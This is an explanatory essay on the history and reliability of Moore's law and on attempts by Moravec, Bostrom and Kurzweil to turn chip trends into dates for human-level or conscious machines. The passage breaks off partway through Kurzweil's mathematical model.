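# Can Moore's law predict when human-level or sentient machines will arrive?

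## What is Moore's law, and why would it say anything about thinking machines?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. It is named after Gordon Moore, a chemist who ran the research laboratory at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. Moore published the first version in a trade magazine in 1965 as a ten-year forecast about the cheapest way to build electronic circuits, and none of it concerned intelligence.

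Since the 1980s, though, forecasters have extended the same curve to the point where a computer would match the human brain, and used it to predict when machines will be as clever as people, or even conscious. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge noted that hardware had improved along "an amazingly steady curve" for decades. Based on that trend, he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Critics reply that the curve describes one industry and that nobody has tested a link between it and minds. Much of the dispute is about how far these later claims go beyond Moore's original one.

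### What Moore wrote in 1965

An integrated circuit, or chip, is an electronic circuit that a manufacturer prints onto a thin slice of silicon. It contains transistors (tiny electronic switches) and simpler parts such as resistors. In 1965 chips had few buyers outside the military, because most customers thought them expensive and unreliable. Moore (2006) recalled in *Moore's Law at 40* that some supported this view with a calculation. If only 20 percent of transistors worked when they left the factory, a chip with eight of them would work with probability 0.2 to the eighth power, or less than three in a million.

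Moore wanted to change those customers' minds. His argument in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) rests on a U-shaped curve that relates the cost per component to the number of components on a chip. Processing a piece of silicon costs about the same however many components it carries, so adding components to a simple chip lowers the cost of each one. But a single defect can ruin a whole chip, and complex chips are more likely to have one. Past a certain point, the cost of rejected chips outweighs the saving, and the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Better manufacturing was lowering the whole curve and moving its lowest point toward larger circuits. Moore expected the lowest point to reach about 1,000 components by 1970, with each component costing a tenth of what it did in 1965.

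Moore's original forecast was about the number of components per chip at which each component was cheapest, not the largest number that could fit. That number had been growing by "roughly a factor of two per year", and Moore saw no reason for the pace to change much for at least ten years. At that rate, it would reach 65,000 by 1975.

Moore had little data behind this prediction. The Computer History Museum, in *1965*, counts five points, from 1959 to 1964, in the internal Fairchild paper that grew into the article. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *The End of Moore's Law*, finds only four real ones in the published graph: 8, 16, 32 and 64 components for the years 1962 to 1965. The 1959 point is a single transistor, from before Fairchild made any integrated circuits, and the 1965 point was a device still in the company's laboratory. Ten doublings from 64 give 65,536, which is presumably where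 the 65,000 came from. Forty years later, Moore said, "I never had any idea it was going to be at all precise," in a public conversation with Carver Mead, the Caltech professor who had coined the name "Moore's law" (transcribed in Microprocessor Report, 2005).

### Two years, and then eighteen months

Moore (1975) returned to the curve in a speech, *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, and broke its growth since 1959 into causes. Annual doubling over those sixteen years meant an increase of about 65,000-fold. Larger chips explained a factor of 20 and finer lines a factor of 32, or 640 together. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", because designers had been squeezing wasted space out of their layouts.

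In 1975, Moore expected chips to keep getting larger and their lines finer. But the newest memory chips had hardly any wasted space left, so he expected cleverer design to contribute only one more factor of four. He therefore predicted that growth would slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade, though by his later account it slowed at once. This reasoning was better than his 1965 extrapolation because it considered what had caused the growth and which of those causes would soon be exhausted.

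The figure of 18 months may be the most widely quoted version of the law, but neither text contains it. "I never said 18 months," Moore said in 1997, in Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*. Dave House, who had spent 22 years at Intel, explained the number at the 2005 event. Doubling the transistors every two years allowed the performance of Intel's processors to double about every 18 months, and the company advertised the faster figure because performance sold processors. House said people then confused the two, and Moore credited him with the change. Tom Halfhill had written in Microprocessor Report (2004) that people split the difference between 12 and 24 months. House's version is more convincing because he was there. Intel did little to clear up the confusion. At a 1997 company event, according to Intel's *Keynote Transcript*, the person introducing Moore joked that Moore had caught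 18 fish one day and settled on 18 months.

Two years is the doubling time for the number of components on a chip, while 18 months is the doubling time for processor performance. Anyone who uses the 18-month figure to forecast thinking machines is therefore projecting performance rather than component count.

### The arithmetic of doubling

If a quantity doubles every T years, the time t that it takes to grow from its current level to the level needed is

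t = T × log2(needed / current)

Log2 of a number is how many times 1 must double to reach it. Log2 of 8 is 3, because 1 doubled three times makes 8. If a task needs a computer 1,000 times as powerful as today's, the wait is about ten doublings, because log2 of 1,000 is almost 10. If each doubling takes two years, that is about 20 years.

The same formula can also be solved for the doubling time, given two measurements. According to Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts*, the average microprocessor had 2,308 transistors in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021. That is a 25-million-fold increase, or 24.6 doublings in 50 years, for an average doubling time of 2.03 years.

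Small changes in the doubling time T have large effects on the projected number of components. Halfhill started from Moore's 50 components in 1965 and applied each of the three popular doubling times up to 2004. The results are in the last column.

| Doubling time | Wait for a 1,000-fold increase | Components per chip by 2004, from 50 in 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 10 years | 27.4 trillion |
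| 18 months | 15 years | 3.3 billion |
| 24 months | 20 years | 37 million |

A mistake about how much computing power the task needs affects the forecast less than a mistake about the doubling time, which lengthens or shortens the entire wait. If the task needs ten times more computing power than the forecaster thought, the wait grows by only 3.3 doublings, a little under seven years at the two-year pace.

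On an ordinary chart, a quantity that keeps doubling looks almost flat for years and then rises steeply. Moore instead drew his graph on a logarithmic scale, where each notch up the vertical axis doubles the quantity. The notch marked 3 stands for 8 components and the notch marked 13 for 8,192. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals climbs one notch per interval, which traces a straight line. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) explains that a straight line on such an axis means the growth rate is constant.

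Straight lines appeal to forecasters largely because they are easy to extend. The logarithmic scale also makes errors look small. A forecast of 65,000 components that is wrong by a factor of two is off by only one notch on an axis of sixteen.

### Measuring a computer's speed

To compare a computer with a brain, forecasters need to measure how much work each does, which a count of components doesn't show. They usually use operations per second, the number of elementary steps a machine carries out each second. Older forecasts use MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. According to the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes advanced technologies, the early electronic computer ENIAC ran at less than 0.01 MIPS and a classic Macintosh at about a third of one MIPS.

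Newer work counts floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that scientific software uses. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOPS, with a final S, normally means operations per second, which is a speed. AI developers use FLOP to state training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. There is no fixed conversion between MIPS and FLOPS, because one instruction may perform several arithmetic operations or none.

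Economic forecasts need one more measure, price-performance: the amount of computation per second that a fixed sum of money buys.

### From chips to minds

A "thinking machine" can mean a machine with human-level AI or a sentient one. Human-level AI can do the full range of intellectual work a human can. Sentience, or consciousness, is the capacity for subjective experience, such as feeling pain or seeing red. People can at least try to test for human-level AI by giving a machine tasks, but good performance does not settle whether the machine feels anything while doing them. Intellectual ability and sentience may well occur separately, since a mouse presumably feels pain but cannot do accounting, and accounting software presumably feels nothing. Forecasters often conflate the two. Vinge, for example, wrote in a single phrase of computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.

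The roboticist Hans Moravec stated the general idea in one sentence. The arrival of intelligent machines, wrote Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, "is paced by the growth of computing power". Spelled out in full, the argument from Moore's law to a sentient machine has five links:

1. Components per chip keep doubling.
2. Computation gets cheaper at a similar rate.
3. At some date, an affordable computer matches the processing power of the brain.
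4. Software turns that power into human-level intelligence.
5. Intelligence brings sentience.

Each link needs its own evidence, because good evidence for one does little to support the next. A long industrial record documents the doubling of components, although Fortune (2024) judged the law "no longer valid" in the strict sense.

Cheaper computation is a separate trend from denser chips. The price of computing could stall while chips grew denser, or fall for other reasons, such as the use of chips designed for one kind of job. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) described a chart he had compiled in 1974, on which a transistor cost $100 in 1950, $1 in 1960 and one cent in 1970. At that rate, the price halved every year and a half. Yet by Moravec's own account, the computers available to AI researchers stayed at about 1 MIPS for some 35 years, so cheaper transistors did not by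 themselves give those researchers faster machines.

Grace (2015), writing for the research group AI Impacts, listed what a forecaster needs to know to predict when brain-equivalent hardware will arrive: the price of computing, how fast that price is falling, how much hardware it takes to do what a brain does, and how much anyone would pay for it. Price records cover only the first two. The third requires an estimate of how much computing the brain does, which chip makers' records don't provide.

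Moore was cautious about software. When the Scientific American interviewer suggested that getting computers to understand speech was as much a software problem as a hardware one, Moore called it "more of a software problem". He added that very capable hardware lets programmers try other approaches, and gave the example of chess, which is a software problem but still requires a powerful machine to play in reasonable time. He was willing to bet that people would be able to converse with their computers within 50 years, and probably within 20. If Moore was right about chess and speech, faster chips give programmers more methods to try, but someone still has to find one that works.

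The step from intelligence to sentience has the least to do with chips. Operations per second and dollars per transistor measure hardware, and we would need a theory of consciousness to know whether they bear on experience at all. Someone could accept every step of the argument up to human-level AI and still think the resulting machine would feel nothing.

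## Is Moore's law a law, a trend or a target?

Moore's law describes how fast one industry has improved its products and is not a law of nature. A law of nature, such as the law of gravity, holds whatever people do, and physicists can use it to work out what would happen in cases nobody has tried. Friedman and Hanbicki (2021), in *Prolegomena To Any Future Device Physics*, think "regularity" would be a better word than "law". A regularity is a pattern in past observations, and anyone who extends it assumes that whatever produced the pattern will continue.

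Writers on technology disagree about what keeps Moore's law going. The historian Cyrus Mody sets out two opposing views in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore’s Law?*, written for the law's fiftieth anniversary. Kevin Kelly, a former editor of Wired, thinks the pace is inherent in the materials of microelectronics, so people can do little to speed it up and perhaps not much to slow it down. The historian David Brock thinks it is closer to a law passed by Congress, which the leading firms agreed to keep because it helped them coordinate. Brock says it "has not and will not happen of its own accord". Mody mostly agrees with Brock, and adds that if the market for microprocessors vanished, nobody would have the money or the motive to keep the law going.

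If Kelly is right, a forecaster can extend the curve until the materials reach their physical limits, but if Brock is right, the forecaster also has to predict what chip makers will want and be able to afford. It would help to check how regular the trend has been before choosing between these views.

### How well Intel's chips fit the curve

The obvious way to check Moore's law is to double an early chip's transistor count at the stated rate and compare the result with a later chip. Ilkka Tuomi remarked in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) that surprisingly few people who cite the law seem to have done this. Tuomi did it with figures from Intel's own web page, which listed 2,250 transistors for the company's first microprocessor in 1971 and 42 million for the Pentium 4 in 2000.

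If transistor counts had doubled every 18 months from 1971, the Pentium 4 would have had about 1.4 billion more transistors than it did, an error of some 3,400 percent. Doubling every two years overshoots the actual count by only about 10 million.

These errors are easier to judge when expressed as time. The two-year curve reaches 42 million transistors seven or eight months early, which is very good for a 29-year extrapolation. The 18-month curve gets there in 1992, nearly eight years early. The two endpoints imply an average doubling time of 24.5 months, so Tuomi's first test refutes the 18-month version for transistor counts but not the two-year version.

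Yet Tuomi concluded that Moore's law "never was valid". The main evidence is a second test, which fitted a separate trend to each period, using nearly all the processors Intel had sold up to the Pentium III. The number of transistors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade of microprocessors, about every 33 months after the 80386 family arrived, and about every 54 months in the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families.

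The choice of chips probably explains part of how the average can be 24.5 months when growth slowed that much. Tuomi included cheap and mobile variants, which often shared a design with earlier models, whereas Moore's 1975 curve followed the most complex chips on the market. The rest is due to cache, a fast memory that Intel had put on the same piece of silicon as the processor since its 486 series. In the late 1990s, Intel began to move additional cache there from separate chips. Memory packs transistors much more tightly than processing circuits do. A Celeron processor that Intel released in June 1998 had 7.5 million transistors, and a version with the additional cache built in, released a few months later, had 19 million. Most of the Pentium 4's transistors were also cache.

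The transistor count caught up with the two-year curve partly because Intel put more cache on the chip. In 1997, before that change, the Pentium II was about two and a half years behind schedule. An error of that size matters little to someone predicting human-level AI forty years ahead. The reliance on cache is a bigger problem, because cache helps a processor by reducing the time it spends waiting, not by doubling the circuits that do the computing.

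### Speed and price

Forecasts of thinking machines usually project speed or price-performance instead of transistor counts, and Tuomi's evidence on those measures is more mixed. The speed ratings of Intel's processors, in millions of instructions per second, rose about tenfold in the first ten years, doubling roughly every three years. That was half the pace Intel later advertised. After the 80286 chip of 1982, the ratings stopped rising for about three and a half years. Tuomi warned that instructions per second are a poor measure, because one instruction may handle a single bit of data or a great many. Later processors handled more data at a time, so their speed probably increased more than the ratings indicate.

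Tuomi reviewed studies in which economists adjusted computer prices for quality. They compared computers with different specifications to estimate what buyers pay for extra speed or memory, then used the estimates to calculate how much the price of an equally good machine had fallen. Tuomi converted the yearly falls into halving times and found none as short as 18 months.

Tuomi's conversion contains a mistake. One study, by Berndt and colleagues, estimated that desktop prices fell 41 percent a year between 1994 and 1999. At that rate, a price drops to 35 percent of its original level in two years, so it halves in much less than the 24 months Tuomi gave. Tuomi seems to have calculated how long something growing by 41 percent a year takes to double. The last column below gives the corrected figures. The economist Pakes made the lower estimate for the late 1990s.

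| Quality-adjusted PC prices | Fall per year | Halving time in Tuomi | Corrected halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berndt and colleagues, 1976–1989 | 18% | 50 months | 42 months |
| Berndt and colleagues, 1989–1994 | 34% | 28 months | 20 months |
| Berndt and colleagues, 1994–1999 | 41% | 24 months | 16 months |
| Pakes, 1995–2000 | 17% | 53 months | 45 months |

By Berndt and colleagues' figures, prices in the late 1990s fell *faster* than the popular 18-month rule predicts, so Tuomi was wrong to say that the data never supported it. But Tuomi's other complaint about prices still holds, because the halving time fell from 42 months to 16 within a generation, and two careful methods applied to nearly the same years give 16 and 45 months. Anyone extrapolating from a steady historical rate therefore has to choose which rate to use.

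### Did the 1965 forecast come true?

Moore became famous for forecasting that the cheapest kind of chip would have 65,000 components by 1975. Tuomi says the forecast was wrong, but histories of the law often call it a success. Robert Schaller, for instance, whom Tuomi quotes, writes in his history that a 1975 memory chip contained "almost 65,000 components".

When Moore gave the 1975 speech, Intel was about to release the chip in question, which stored 16,384 bits. According to Tuomi, Moore placed it at roughly 32,000 components on his graph but used about 64,000 in his calculations in the same speech. Intel sold the chip for a few months and dropped it. An ordinary 16,384-bit memory chip from the same year had about 16,000 transistors and as many capacitors, or some 32,000 components if you count both. Intel's first 64-kilobit memory did not come out until 1979.

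The disagreement is therefore partly about what to count. Moore's forecast was off by one doubling in ten if the fair figure is 32,000, and by two if it is 16,384. Either would be a good result for a ten-year forecast from a handful of data points. Moore also credited clever design with a factor of about 100, which shrinks to about 50 with 32,000 components and about 26 with 16,384.

A bigger difficulty is that the forecast was about the cheapest kind of chip, and new chips are rarely the cheapest. Tuomi shows that the 16-kilobit memory chip could be dated to 1976, when it became available, or to 1983, when shipments suggest that production costs had reached their best level. If the 1983 date is used, the forecast came true years late. It looks accurate only if it is judged by the most advanced chip instead of the cheapest, as Moore did in 1975.

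### A moving definition

That was the first of several such changes. In a 1979 paper, Moore labelled the growth curve a "limit", and most of the Intel chips on the graph fell short of it by a factor of ten to a thousand. Later writers applied the name to processor speed, then to the power of whole computers, then to the price of that power. In Mody's view, people kept reformulating the law to keep it accurate.

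The choice of data also helped. Moore's 1975 graph has no chips between 1965 and 1968. Moore explained in 1979 that hardly any product in those years came near the complexity that factories could achieve, because designers had not worked out how to use so many components. Calculators and memory chips, which could use them, then solved this problem for the industry. When Robert Noyce, Moore's co-founder at Intel, reprinted the graph in Science in 1977, its title no longer specified "complex" circuits. Readers could easily take it to show that chips in general had grown more complex without interruption for almost twenty years.

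Chips did become millions of times more complex, but a law as flexible as Moore's is hard to fail. Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Semiconductor* says that chips with 30 billion transistors still complied in 2017 with Moore's 1975 prediction. Whether they did depends on where the doubling starts. Doubling every two years from Intel's first microprocessor gives 19 billion by 2017, so those chips were ahead of schedule. Starting from the 16,384 bits of the 1975 memory chip gives 34 billion, which puts them almost exactly on schedule. Starting from the 65,000 components of Moore's forecast gives 136 billion, which puts them more than four years late.

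### A pace that chip makers set for themselves

If silicon itself did not set the pace, something else must have kept it fairly steady. The most common explanation is that the forecast was partly self-fulfilling. In *Knowing Machines* (1996), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that patterns of technical change persist partly because engineers believe they will.

MacKenzie's best evidence comes from supercomputers. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, people in that business broadly agreed on how fast speeds would rise, for example tenfold every five years. The designer of a machine called the ETA10 told MacKenzie that it had to be ten times as fast as its predecessor, or rivals would beat it. An expert on chips expected the components to become about four times as fast, so the designer used enough processors working in parallel to supply the remaining factor of 2.5. The expected rate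 also discouraged designers from aiming higher, because a faster machine would have cost more and been more likely to fail.

Chip makers had an even stronger reason to agree on a pace. A new generation of chips needs new materials, machines and factory steps, which come from different companies and must all be ready at the same time. Mody describes the law as a target that companies could aim for without having to know each other's plans. According to Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, Intel depended on its suppliers to stay on the curve, so Moore and close associates promoted it throughout the industry. They also set up the national and later international "roadmaps", shared plans that listed what the industry would need and by when. According to Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, Moore came to accept the name "Moore's law" once it was something that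 "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress".

Competition kept chipmakers on schedule, because a firm that fell behind or tried to move too far ahead could lose the market to its rivals. Around 1980, several American firms tried to build the next generation of memory chips, with 64 kilobits, using techniques they would need for the generation after, and they ran into delays. Japanese firms improved their existing designs instead, got to market almost two years earlier and took most of the sales.

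Tuomi, by contrast, denies that Moore's law drove anything. On Tuomi's account, chips improved quickly because the industry had unusually little trouble finding buyers outside it. Makers of calculators, then of minicomputers and mainframes, then of personal computers, created new demand just when chip firms were running out of customers, and the internet did the same in the 1990s. Software helped too, since each new operating system needed a faster machine. When demand failed, as it did in 1984 and 1985, chip makers closed factories regardless of Moore's law.

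Tuomi is surely right that a target cannot create customers, but demand alone does not explain why dozens of companies moved at about the same speed, whereas a shared schedule does. The two accounts fit together fairly well, since customers paid for the progress and companies used the target to decide how much to attempt at a time. It is less clear how tightly the target constrained them. Tuomi noticed that the international roadmap of 2001 defined Moore's law as doubling every 18 months but assumed doubling every three years in its own near-term forecasts for microprocessors. This inconsistency suggests that the industry may not really have been steering by the law.

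The self-fulfilling account explains why the trend could last for decades, since thousands of people were working to keep it going. It also means that the trend could end because they stopped, for reasons a forecaster would not find by looking at the curve. The account gives no ground for expecting a similar regularity in machine intelligence, which had no such roadmap.

### How much more research each doubling took

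Keeping to the schedule took steadily more research effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) report in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

To get this figure, the economists added up research spending by Intel, Fairchild, Samsung and more than two dozen other chip and equipment makers. They divided it by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Then they defined

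research productivity = growth rate of chip density / effective number of researchers

In the 2017 version of the paper, Bloom and colleagues assumed that density grew at a constant 35 percent a year, which with continuous compounding is a doubling every two years. Research productivity is this growth rate divided by research effort, so if effort rises 18-fold while the growth rate stays constant, productivity falls 18-fold. The exact figure depends on whose spending is counted, and the most conservative choice gives an 8-fold fall between 1971 and 2014. Any slowdown in Moore's law would make the fall larger, because the firms would have achieved less growth for the same spending.

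One can object to the word "harder". Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that after 25 doublings chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. The next doubling therefore adds about 32 million times as much density as the first did, so it is not surprising that it needs more people. On this view, it is odd to expect a fixed number of researchers to produce exponential growth.

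That is a fair criticism of the economists' baseline, but it doesn't change the rise in research effort, which is what matters for extrapolation. While Moore's graph stayed a straight line, research effort doubled about every ten years. If progress is proportional to effort, as the formula assumes, then cutting research back to its 1971 level in 2014 would have stretched the doubling time from two years to about 36. This counts against Kelly's idea that people could do little to slow the law down, since they could probably have slowed it a great deal by spending less on research.

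### What slowed, and when

People have been announcing the end of Moore's law for decades, usually too early. The confusion arises partly because several kinds of progress used to go together but did not all slow at the same time.

Speed was the first to falter. Until about 2005, smaller transistors were also faster and produced no more heat for each square millimetre of chip. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM had explained why in 1974, and engineers call the effect Dennard scaling. The power a transistor uses when it switches is proportional to

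C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores for a given voltage), V the voltage and f the number of times it switches per second. Suppose engineers make every dimension 1.4 times smaller and lower the voltage by the same factor. C falls by 1.4 and V² by about 2, while the smaller transistor can switch 1.4 times as often. Overall, each transistor uses half the power. It also takes up half the area, so the heat per square millimetre stays the same.

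This worked only while the voltage could keep falling. At low voltages, transistors leak current even when they are off, and the power wasted eventually exceeds the power saved. If the voltage stays fixed, the same shrinking fits twice as many transistors into the space without reducing the power each one uses, so the heat per square millimetre doubles with every generation. Chip makers therefore stopped raising the switching rate, and according to Friedman and Hanbicki, processor clock speeds levelled off in about 2005.

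Transistor counts kept rising after that, but designers now had to use the extra transistors for several processors working side by side, which speeds up only jobs that programmers can split into parts. A forecaster who had treated components and speed as a single trend would have predicted speed wrongly, even though the number of components was still rising as expected.

Density has its own limits, because a transistor cannot be smaller than the atoms it is made of. Tuomi cites a calculation from 2000 by the physicists Birnbaum and Williams that if transistors kept shrinking as before, by 2020 there would be less than one electron available to switch each of them. Engineers got around some obstacles by changing the transistor's shape as well as its size. Friedman and Hanbicki expect such methods to sustain parts of Moore's law for only a short while. They also cite a US Department of Energy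 projection that by about 2037 the world's computers would need more power than is available. Known improvements of the traditional kind would delay this by only about five years.

Rising costs may limit Moore's law before the size of atoms does. In 1965 Moore treated the cost of processing a piece of silicon as fixed, but the price of a new chip factory rose roughly exponentially, reaching $2 billion by 2002. If the cost of processing a square centimetre of silicon doubles each time the number of transistors on it doubles, transistors get no cheaper. Moore often predicted that the expense of factories, rather than physics, would set the limit.

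### The pace of AI chips

Today's AI models run mainly on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, which carry out thousands of simple operations at once. Training a neural network splits very well into parts that can run at the same time, so the end of rising clock speeds affected these chips less than it affected ordinary processors.

The price-performance of AI chips is still improving at roughly the pace of Moore's law. The research group Epoch AI estimated how much computing a dollar bought across all the AI chips sold in each quarter. After inflation, the figure rose from about 560 billion bit-operations per second in early 2023 to about 1.4 trillion at the end of 2025. The fitted trend is growth of 49 percent a year, or a doubling about every 21 months. Most of the gain came from more powerful chips rather than cheaper ones. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as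 its P100 did in 2016, after inflation.

This is a different quantity from the one Moore plotted, and it can grow for other reasons. One is that newer chips can calculate with shorter, less precise numbers, which is faster and often good enough for AI. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses one standard format, with about seven decimal digits, so that old and new chips are comparable, but its figures therefore leave out the faster formats. Epoch AI's unit accounts for the length of the numbers.

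The series also covers only three years. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent growth a year, which corresponds to doubling times between 16 and 27 months. That range includes both Moore's two years and Intel's 18 months, so the data cannot distinguish between them. Over four decades, the difference comes to more than six doublings, or a factor of about 100.

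## How is a chip trend turned into a date?

To get a date from a chip trend, a forecaster has to combine it with an estimate of how much computing the brain does. The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate how many operations per second a computer would need to do what a human brain does.
2. Choose a type of machine, usually by price, and find out how fast it is today.
3. Choose a doubling time T.
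4. Solve for the year in which the machine catches up.

The fourth step uses the doubling formula from the first section, with a starting year added:

year = starting year + T × log2(brain speed / machine speed)

If the brain is a million times as fast as a home computer, for instance, the computer needs about 20 doublings to catch up. At one doubling every 18 months, that takes 30 years. This estimates when hardware would match the brain, but not whether suitable software would exist by then.

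The arithmetic is easy, so most of the disagreement is about the inputs. The numbers are so large that they are easier to read as powers of ten. For example, 10^14 is a 1 followed by 14 zeros, or 100 trillion.

### Moravec: scaling up the retina

To estimate the brain's speed in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) looked for nervous tissue whose work engineers had already programmed computers to do. The retina, a thin layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, was a good candidate because it picks out edges and movement, which robots with cameras also have to do.

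About a million nerve fibres run from the retina to the brain, and each carries information about an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. The retina updates this information about ten times a second, which makes ten million detections per second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS, to do the retina's work. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied this figure by 100,000 and got 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

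That is only 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Moravec accepted that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses per second. The estimate assumes very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, without modelling each neuron.

As a check, Moravec used Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue played chess at a speed equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, or a thirtieth of the estimate for a whole brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would fit the estimate. This is weak support, since nobody knows what share of a grandmaster's brainpower goes into chess, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

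For the second input, Moravec chose a machine costing $1,000. The fastest supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million MIPS, and those built ten years later would be more than powerful enough to match a brain. But they cost tens of millions of dollars, and Moravec expected nobody to waste one on work that any human could do. For the doubling time, Moravec reported that computer capacity had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. Extending this trend put 100 million MIPS in a home computer in the 2020s. Moravec expected existing chip technology to last another decade, after which components based on quantum effects would gradually replace it.

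Moravec got the date by extending a graph, but the formula shows how much it depends on the doubling time. In 1998, by Moravec's account, individual AI programs had about 500 MIPS to run on. If we take that as the speed of the cheap machine, reaching 100 million MIPS takes 17.6 doublings. Doubling every 12 months gives about 2015, every 18 months gives 2024, and every two years gives 2033. Moravec wrote that the machines would appear in the 2020s "at the present rate", but that forecast fits the 18-month rate of the 1980s, while the rate given for the late 1990s leads to an earlier date.

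The predicted date also depends on the price chosen. Grace calculated that a $1,000 "brain" that lasted a few years and worked 40 hours a week would cost 16 cents an hour, although it could earn several hundred times as much. She expected someone to build one by the time it cost $1 million, a bit over a decade before the price reached $1,000. Moravec's threshold does seem too strict, since employers would hardly wait for the price to fall that far.

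Spending much more on each machine, however, brings the date forward by only a few years. In a discussion published with the essay, the economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec whether AI would progress faster if a few researchers got all the computers. Moravec answered with a simple model in which 1,000 researchers each start with a 100-MIPS computer and the cost of computing halves every year. Each researcher has 100 million MIPS by year 20. If all but ten lost their jobs and the savings bought each of the ten a machine 100 times as expensive, they would have the hardware in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could get through the necessary trial and error by then.

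The shakiest part of Moravec's estimate is the step from the retina to the whole brain. Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote a long study of brain simulation, objected in the same discussion that the retina is flat and very regular, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that could do much more computing. Sandberg also tried scaling by the number of neurons, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times higher in the brain than in the retina, and got only 1 to 10 million MIPS. Sandberg concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten to a hundred times too small, but a smaller ratio makes it too large. A third method, counting the signals passing between small columns of cells in the cortex, gave Sandberg 10 billion MIPS.

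Moravec replied that volume is a better guide than the number of neurons, because evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one twice the size. But he conceded that the retina might do more or less computing for its size than the rest of the brain. Sandberg's two alternatives differ by a factor of at least 1,000, and Moravec's figure lies between them.

### Bostrom: two estimates and a time limit

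In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) used the same method but started with the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 trillion operations per second. More money would not have bought much more speed in the short term, since a machine only twice as fast was on order for $94 million.

Bostrom used Moravec's 10^14 as the lower estimate of the brain's speed. For the upper estimate, he assumed that a computer would have to simulate every neuron and every synapse, as the connections between neurons are called:

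100 billion neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10^17

Bostrom counted each bit as one operation and estimated a total of 10^17 operations. He thought the true value could not be much higher, but might be much lower because large groups of neurons often fire together and duplicate each other's work.

The lower estimate is 67 times the speed of the 1997 supercomputer, or about six doublings. Supercomputers would reach that speed in 2004 if speed doubles every 12 months, and in 2007 if it doubles every 18 months. Bostrom gave the range as 2004 to 2008. The upper estimate takes 16 doublings, which gives 2014 or 2022. Bostrom's dates are 2015 and 2024, which fit the unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10^17, or 17.3 doublings. Bostrom added that AI researchers might have to wait up to another ten years, since they would not be the first to get the best supercomputers.

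Bostrom also wrote that Moore's law "hasn't got much predictive power beyond, say, the next fifteen years", or after about 2012. Processors might keep doubling in speed after that, but nobody could use Moore's law to argue that they would. Forecasters would instead have to study what was physically possible, and they cannot learn from that when anyone will build it. By this standard, Moore's law supports the dates from 2004 to 2008 but not those from 2015 to 2024.

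Bostrom also did not treat the hardware dates as a forecast of when machines would outthink people. The paper sets out a case for superintelligence within the first third of the century, and defines it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. In a 2008 postscript, Bostrom noted that there was also a case against, and put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 percent. His definition leaves open whether such a machine would be conscious.

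### Kurzweil: a curve longer than Moore's law

Bostrom's fifteen-year limit is a problem for anyone extrapolating to the 2040s. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's answer is that Moore's law is only the latest part of a much older curve. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 bought, after inflation, for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. These machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and chips.

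Kurzweil argues that each technology follows an S-shaped curve. It improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off as it nears its limits, and another technology takes over. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace flat chips. A forecaster who accepts this account can extend the trend past the end of Moore's law, because the forecast tracks price-performance, which the next technology would keep improving.

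The points on Kurzweil's logarithmic graph curved upward instead of forming a straight line because the doubling time was shrinking. Price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time of the essay. Kurzweil thinks any evolutionary process speeds up in this way. He wrote in Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine* that as such a process advances, "the time between salient events grows shorter". He calls this the law of accelerating returns and applies it to living things as well as technology.

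*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, contains a mathematical version. Let V be the computing speed that a given sum buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that better knowledge makes faster computers, and that faster computers help people to learn more:

V = c1 × W

rate of change of W = c2 × V

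Here c1 and c2 are constants. Together the equations make knowledge grow in proportion to itself, which is ordinary exponential growth with a fixed doubling time. Kurzweil then adds N, the resources that people devote to computing, which also grow exponentially:

rate of change of W = c2 × N × V

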